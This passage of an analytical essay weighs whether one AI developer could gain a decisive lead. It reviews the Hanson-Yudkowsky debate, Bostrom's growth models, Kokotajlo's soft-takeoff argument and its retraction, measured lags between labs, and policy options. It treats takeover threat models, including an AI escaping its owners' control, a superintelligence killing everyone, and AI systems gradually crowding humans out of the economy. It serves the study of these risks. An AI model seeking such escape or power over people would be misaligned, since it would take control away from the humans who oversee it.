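A more serious objection is that none of the five advances could take over the work of AI researchers, so the cases show competition at a human pace. Developers now use their models for part of that work, yet no model since o1 has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for longer than o1 did. This is slight evidence for Hanson's view, but fully automated research may proceed quite differently from partly automated research.

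### Whether rivals will keep catching up

The second premise depends on what closed the gaps, and on whether a leader could prevent it next time.

| What helped rivals | Where it mattered | What a leader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | AlexNet, the transformer | Stop publishing |
| A public result that convinced them | GPT-3, o1 | Keep the best model inside the company |
| Outputs they could train on | ChatGPT | Keep the best model inside the company |
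| Staff who changed employers | GPT-3, human feedback | Replace researchers with AI |
| Similar money and chips | GPT-4 and later models | Very little without a government's help |
| Their own work on the same idea | Image recognition, reasoning models | Very little |

Companies have already cut back on publishing. Automation could also stop them from losing staff to rivals. Bostrom pointed out that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. He also compared followers to racing cyclists, who get shelter from the rider in front only while they stay close. A company that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them.

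Secrecy has disadvantages, however. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace thought it would be obvious at the time whether to sell or hoard. She noted that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to save it for a private seizure of power. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom added that good researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publications build their reputations.

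Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, expected that a leading project could run for about five years without selling its work, on money from investors, a parent company or a government. In 2019 he noted that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and that its parent company kept paying. Costs have grown since, and a single training run like Grok 4's may cost a billion dollars. Only the largest companies and some governments could pay for several years of such work without selling any of it.

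But a developer can sell its previous model while using a better one internally. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026 while it restricted access to Mythos Preview. Leaders will probably withhold their best work for months at a time, but withholding it for years would mean giving up a lot of revenue.

Sales might even lengthen a lead. RAND, the American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes permanent. A leader's better AI would bring in more business, the leader would reinvest the proceeds, and followers would fall further behind with each cycle. ChatGPT's large audience has not given OpenAI such a lead so far, because Google and Anthropic paid for equally good models with money from other sources.

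The second premise is therefore only partly right. A determined leader could remove several of the things that helped rivals catch up, but it could not easily stop other rich companies from buying chips or having the same ideas.

### What a lead is worth

The third premise compares a length of time with an amount of power, so it needs a rate of progress to connect them. Suppose capability doubles every T months and the second project is L months behind on the same path. The leader's capability is then

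2^(L/T)

times the follower's. The table gives this factor for the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026, and for the 14-month private lead estimated for GPT-3.

| Capability doubles every | 4-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | about 16,000 |

How much a lead of a few months matters could depend heavily on how fast capabilities are doubling. Converting a lead in months into a lead in capability assumes that both projects follow the same path and that the doubling time stays steady during the lead. It also requires a scale on which "twice as capable" has a clear meaning, and benchmark scores don't provide one. One possible scale is effective compute, which counts a better method as if it were extra computing power. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year,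 and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halve the compute needed every 8.4 months. Together these double effective compute about every three and a half months. At that pace, a project with a four-month lead has a little over twice the effective compute of its rival. That is a modest advantage compared with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI used about 67 times as much compute.

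Nobody knows how many times more capable than its rivals a team would need to be to dominate. Christiano suggested in 2014 that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13.3 doublings, so to have that advantage over a rival four months behind, the team would have to double its capability every nine days. By the same reasoning, a company spending $100 billion a year would need to become 100 times more productive, which would take a doubling every 18 days.

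A commenter on Grace's post thought Christiano's requirement was too strict, because a project might only need to overpower the world's armies, or could steal what others produce. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's.

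The most doubtful assumption in the formula is that the lag stays at L months while progress speeds up. A follower spends its four months on several things, including noticing the advance, working out the method, obtaining chips and training the model. Faster research would shorten some of these more than others. Suppose research becomes 12 times as fast, so that the doubling time falls from 12 months to one:

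- If every part of the lag shrinks 12-fold, the lag becomes a third of a month, and the lead is still worth 1.26.
- If half of the lag shrinks and the other half takes as long as before, the lag is about 2.2 months, and the lead is worth 4.5.
- If nothing shrinks, the lead is worth 16.

We can't tell from the record which of these to expect, because research has never sped up that much. The closest case is the faster trend after o1, when open-weight models' lags stayed at several months instead of shrinking in proportion to the speedup.

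### Bostrom on the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, he expects the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible. *The polarity problem* likewise argues that a single winner is more likely when the first powerful system gains power quickly relative to how far behind its rivals are.

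For a sense of typical gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted badly:

| Technology | Approximate gap between first and second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

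The median lead is 20 months, somewhat longer than the private leads estimated for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The followers had help from spies, public information and the knowledge that it could be done. All six cases needed heavy industry, so they may be a poor guide to software, though leading AI models now need a lot of industry too.

Bostrom then showed how a lead could become decisive even if two takeoffs overlap. In his example, each takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach what he called the crossover, when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover.

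One of his growth models makes the same point with numbers. Before the crossover, the system doubles in capability every 18 months. Afterwards its own contribution is added to everyone else's, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If a second project follows exactly the same path four months later, the two compare as follows, with capability at the crossover set to 1:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
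|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 5.6 | 18 times |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 168 times |

For more than a year after the crossover, the two projects would look closely matched. Almost all of the separation happens in the last few months. If AI progress followed this pattern, we would expect short lags up to 2026 whether or not a runaway came later. But Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration, and nobody has shown that real AI research becomes easier at the rate he assumed.

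Followers would be better placed under other forecasts. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. If the share rose evenly, a project four months behind would trail by about nine percentage points. But Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, and four months would be a third of that year.

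### Kokotajlo's argument and what he withdrew

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might be able to take over the world even in a fairly gradual transition. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that during the last three centuries, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

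Kokotajlo thought a lead of that size was quite possible. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets can stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. This answers a common objection to Bostrom, described in *Superintelligence 6*, that a project would have to rival the whole world at producing useful inputs for itself. Kokotajlo also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up along with the research. He saw at least a 30% chance that some project could gain such an advantage.

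By his standard, today's lags are near the bottom of the range. Progress would have to be 90 times as fast for a four-month lead to equal 30 years of industrial progress, and about 26 times as fast for a 14-month lead. Kokotajlo's example slightly overstates the danger, since he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of 30.

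In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published early in 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his earlier argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project has 90 more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If public research then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and 90 ideas is a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

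Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects rely on their own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the push comes instead from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents public research, the time between them shrinks greatly.

The formula 2^(L/T) assumes a fixed lag and leaves out what rivals learn from the leader. Between AlexNet and GPT-3 they learned a lot, because laboratories published most of what they found. Rivals have learned less this way since GPT-4, so a fixed lag is a more reasonable assumption now than when Kokotajlo wrote his retraction. For the lag to grow, the leader would need something its rivals lack, such as many more chips.

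Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to three years could be enough if it lasted, and that leads of this size were common. He also suggested that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably be in a position to win. It might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, so it would not have to defeat one in a war.

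In 2019 he also considered whether the other projects might unite against the leader. He expected this to be difficult because he thought progress came mostly from rare, gifted people talking face to face. That argument looks less convincing now, because developers of GPT-3-like models spent far more on compute than on salaries, and governments can pool chips, or deny them to a rival, more easily than they can pool talent.

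### Automated research with a fixed supply of chips

Whether the doubling time could fall to a month depends on how much AI researchers could achieve without more hardware. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the foom scenario commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team needed very little compute. None of the five cases resembles this, and the transformer and the reasoning models both depended on a lot of compute.

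*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimated that the part of algorithmic progress that does not depend on scale is about 9% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles in eight years. If automated researchers found such improvements ten times as fast, doubling would still take almost ten months, and a project with a four-month lead would be only 1.3 times as efficient as its rivals. A runaway would need either a much larger speed-up or much more hardware, which takes time to build and is hard to conceal.

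This is a real obstacle to a fast takeoff, but the 9% comes from a decade in which compute was growing quickly and researchers had good reason to look for ideas that used it. If chips had been scarce, they might have found more ideas that didn't need more compute. A new design that learned far more from each calculation would also make the estimate irrelevant. The five cases all come from one line of research, so they are weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a different one.

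### A few rich companies or the whole economy

Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread across the whole economy, but the cases suggest they would be shared much more narrowly. Three companies have held first place on the ECI since GPT-4, and eight developers were within about seven months of the frontier in September 2026. Open-weight models let many more people use the technology, but using a model gives far less power than being able to build the next one.

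The difference matters to Hanson's own reasoning about safety. In early 2023 he compared an AI escaping its owners' control to a coup inside an organisation. He expected such coups from time to time, but thought humanity would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world. If three or four companies supplied most of the world's AI, one failure could affect a large part of the economy at once.

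Faster progress would probably make the group smaller. Suppose two companies are three weeks apart, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have been in April 2026, and the best open-weight model is four to six months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, all of them are close. If it doubles every month and the lags stay the same, the leader has 1.6 times the capability of its nearest rival and 16 to 64 times that of the open-weight model. The two companies could still keep each other in check, but everyone else would depend on them.

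The cases are much stronger evidence against a monopoly than for wide distribution. They best fit an oligopoly, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted. Other software markets, such as operating systems, web browsers and search, also have a handful of suppliers.

### Who won the debate of 2008

In 2023 a writer on the forum LessWrong went through the published debate and scored the predictions that the following 15 years had tested. The writer asked whether someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised than someone who had believed Yudkowsky, or less.

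| Question | Who did better, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI programs arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Hanson |
| Would progress depend on large amounts of compute? | Hanson |
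| Would AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Unclear |
| Would a few insights be enough? | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that a different weighting could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Compute counted most against Yudkowsky. In 2008 he made a rough guess that a mind as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996.

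Several readers disagreed, pointing out that developers usually train each new model from scratch and that two language models can't simply exchange knowledge. R1 has since strengthened the review's verdict on sharing, because much smaller models learned a good deal of mathematics from its written reasoning. Hanson was clearly right that improvements to one system would help others, which is the prediction that matters most for private leads.

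Yudkowsky reads the record very differently. He cited AlphaGo Zero, and later told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued. In his view, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specialised domains, whereas GPT-3 did many kinds of task with one simple design. The LessWrong reviewer agreed that this would be evidence for Yudkowsky, but searched the debate for the prediction Yudkowsky remembered making and could not find it. Yudkowsky had argued there that human-level AI would work across many domains, which does not imply that its design would be simple.

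Hanson and Yudkowsky can both be right about what they emphasise. Language models turned out to be more general than Hanson expected, and advances spread between developers more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Since 2023, the evidence on the transformer has also somewhat favoured Yudkowsky on the unclear question about insights, though only because developers had the compute to exploit the transformer.

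Hanson gave his most precise estimate in 2023, when he put the chance of foom at well under one per cent. He reasoned that advances are rarely very large, rarely improve many abilities, and rarely stay secret for long if they are powerful, so an advance with all three properties must be rarer still. How much rarer depends on how often the properties occur together. If each had a one-in-ten chance, the combined chance would be one in a thousand if they were independent, but one in ten if they always coincided. The transformer was both large and broad, and OpenAI kept o1's method private for about a year, so the properties may coincide more often than Hanson assumed. He does not seem to have published a new verdict on the debate since o1 and R1 came out.

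### What each side wants governments to do

Hanson takes the record as a reason to wait. In 2023 he argued that nobody in the year 1500 could have worked out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons, and that people today know just as little about future AI. He would rather save resources for later, or improve the control of existing organisations, and deal with problems once they appear in real systems. He also fears that regulation would stop progress rather than slow it, as he thinks it did with nuclear power.

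Waiting makes sense if problems appear gradually and no venture is large enough to do irreparable harm. The cases give some support to the first condition and much less to the second. In Bostrom's growth model, even the first condition fails at the end, when most of the change comes within a few months.

Yudkowsky does not find short leads reassuring. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* notes that the claim covers any company or group, anywhere on Earth. On this view, several closely matched developers are worse than one, because governments would have to stop all of them. Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on very large clusters of chips. The LessWrong reviewer saw this as a sign that he now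 considers compute more important than he used to, since a ban on hardware would do little to stop a clever program on a desktop computer.

Others draw conclusions from the length of the lead. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to protect a national lead with secrecy and security. By contrast, Bostrom's paper on openness argues that sharing code and ideas makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits, but also brings competitors closer together, so that none can spend time on a safety measure without falling behind.

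The measured lags give a rough estimate of that trade-off. A leader four months ahead can spend up to four months on safety before its rival catches up, if the rival doesn't slow down too. A safeguard that governments impose only on the leading closed models would have about four to seven months to work before an open-weight model of similar general ability came out.

Kokotajlo now favours an agreement between the main competitors. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed him about *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he wrote with many co-authors. It imagines the United States and China being extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither has to race for fear of what the other is hiding. Such a plan is more practical because inspectors would have only a few very large projects at the front to watch. It would also have to cover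 the open-weight developers, because they are only months behind.

Finally, a world without a runaway project is not necessarily safe. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines a transition in which humans control AI reasonably well at first, defences make it harder for any one system to break away, and something like property rights survives. It argues that ordinary humans would probably still die out within a few decades, as AI systems come to run an economy too fast and complicated for people to take part in. Evidence about short leads has no bearing on that danger, because it could arise whether there are few AI developers or many.
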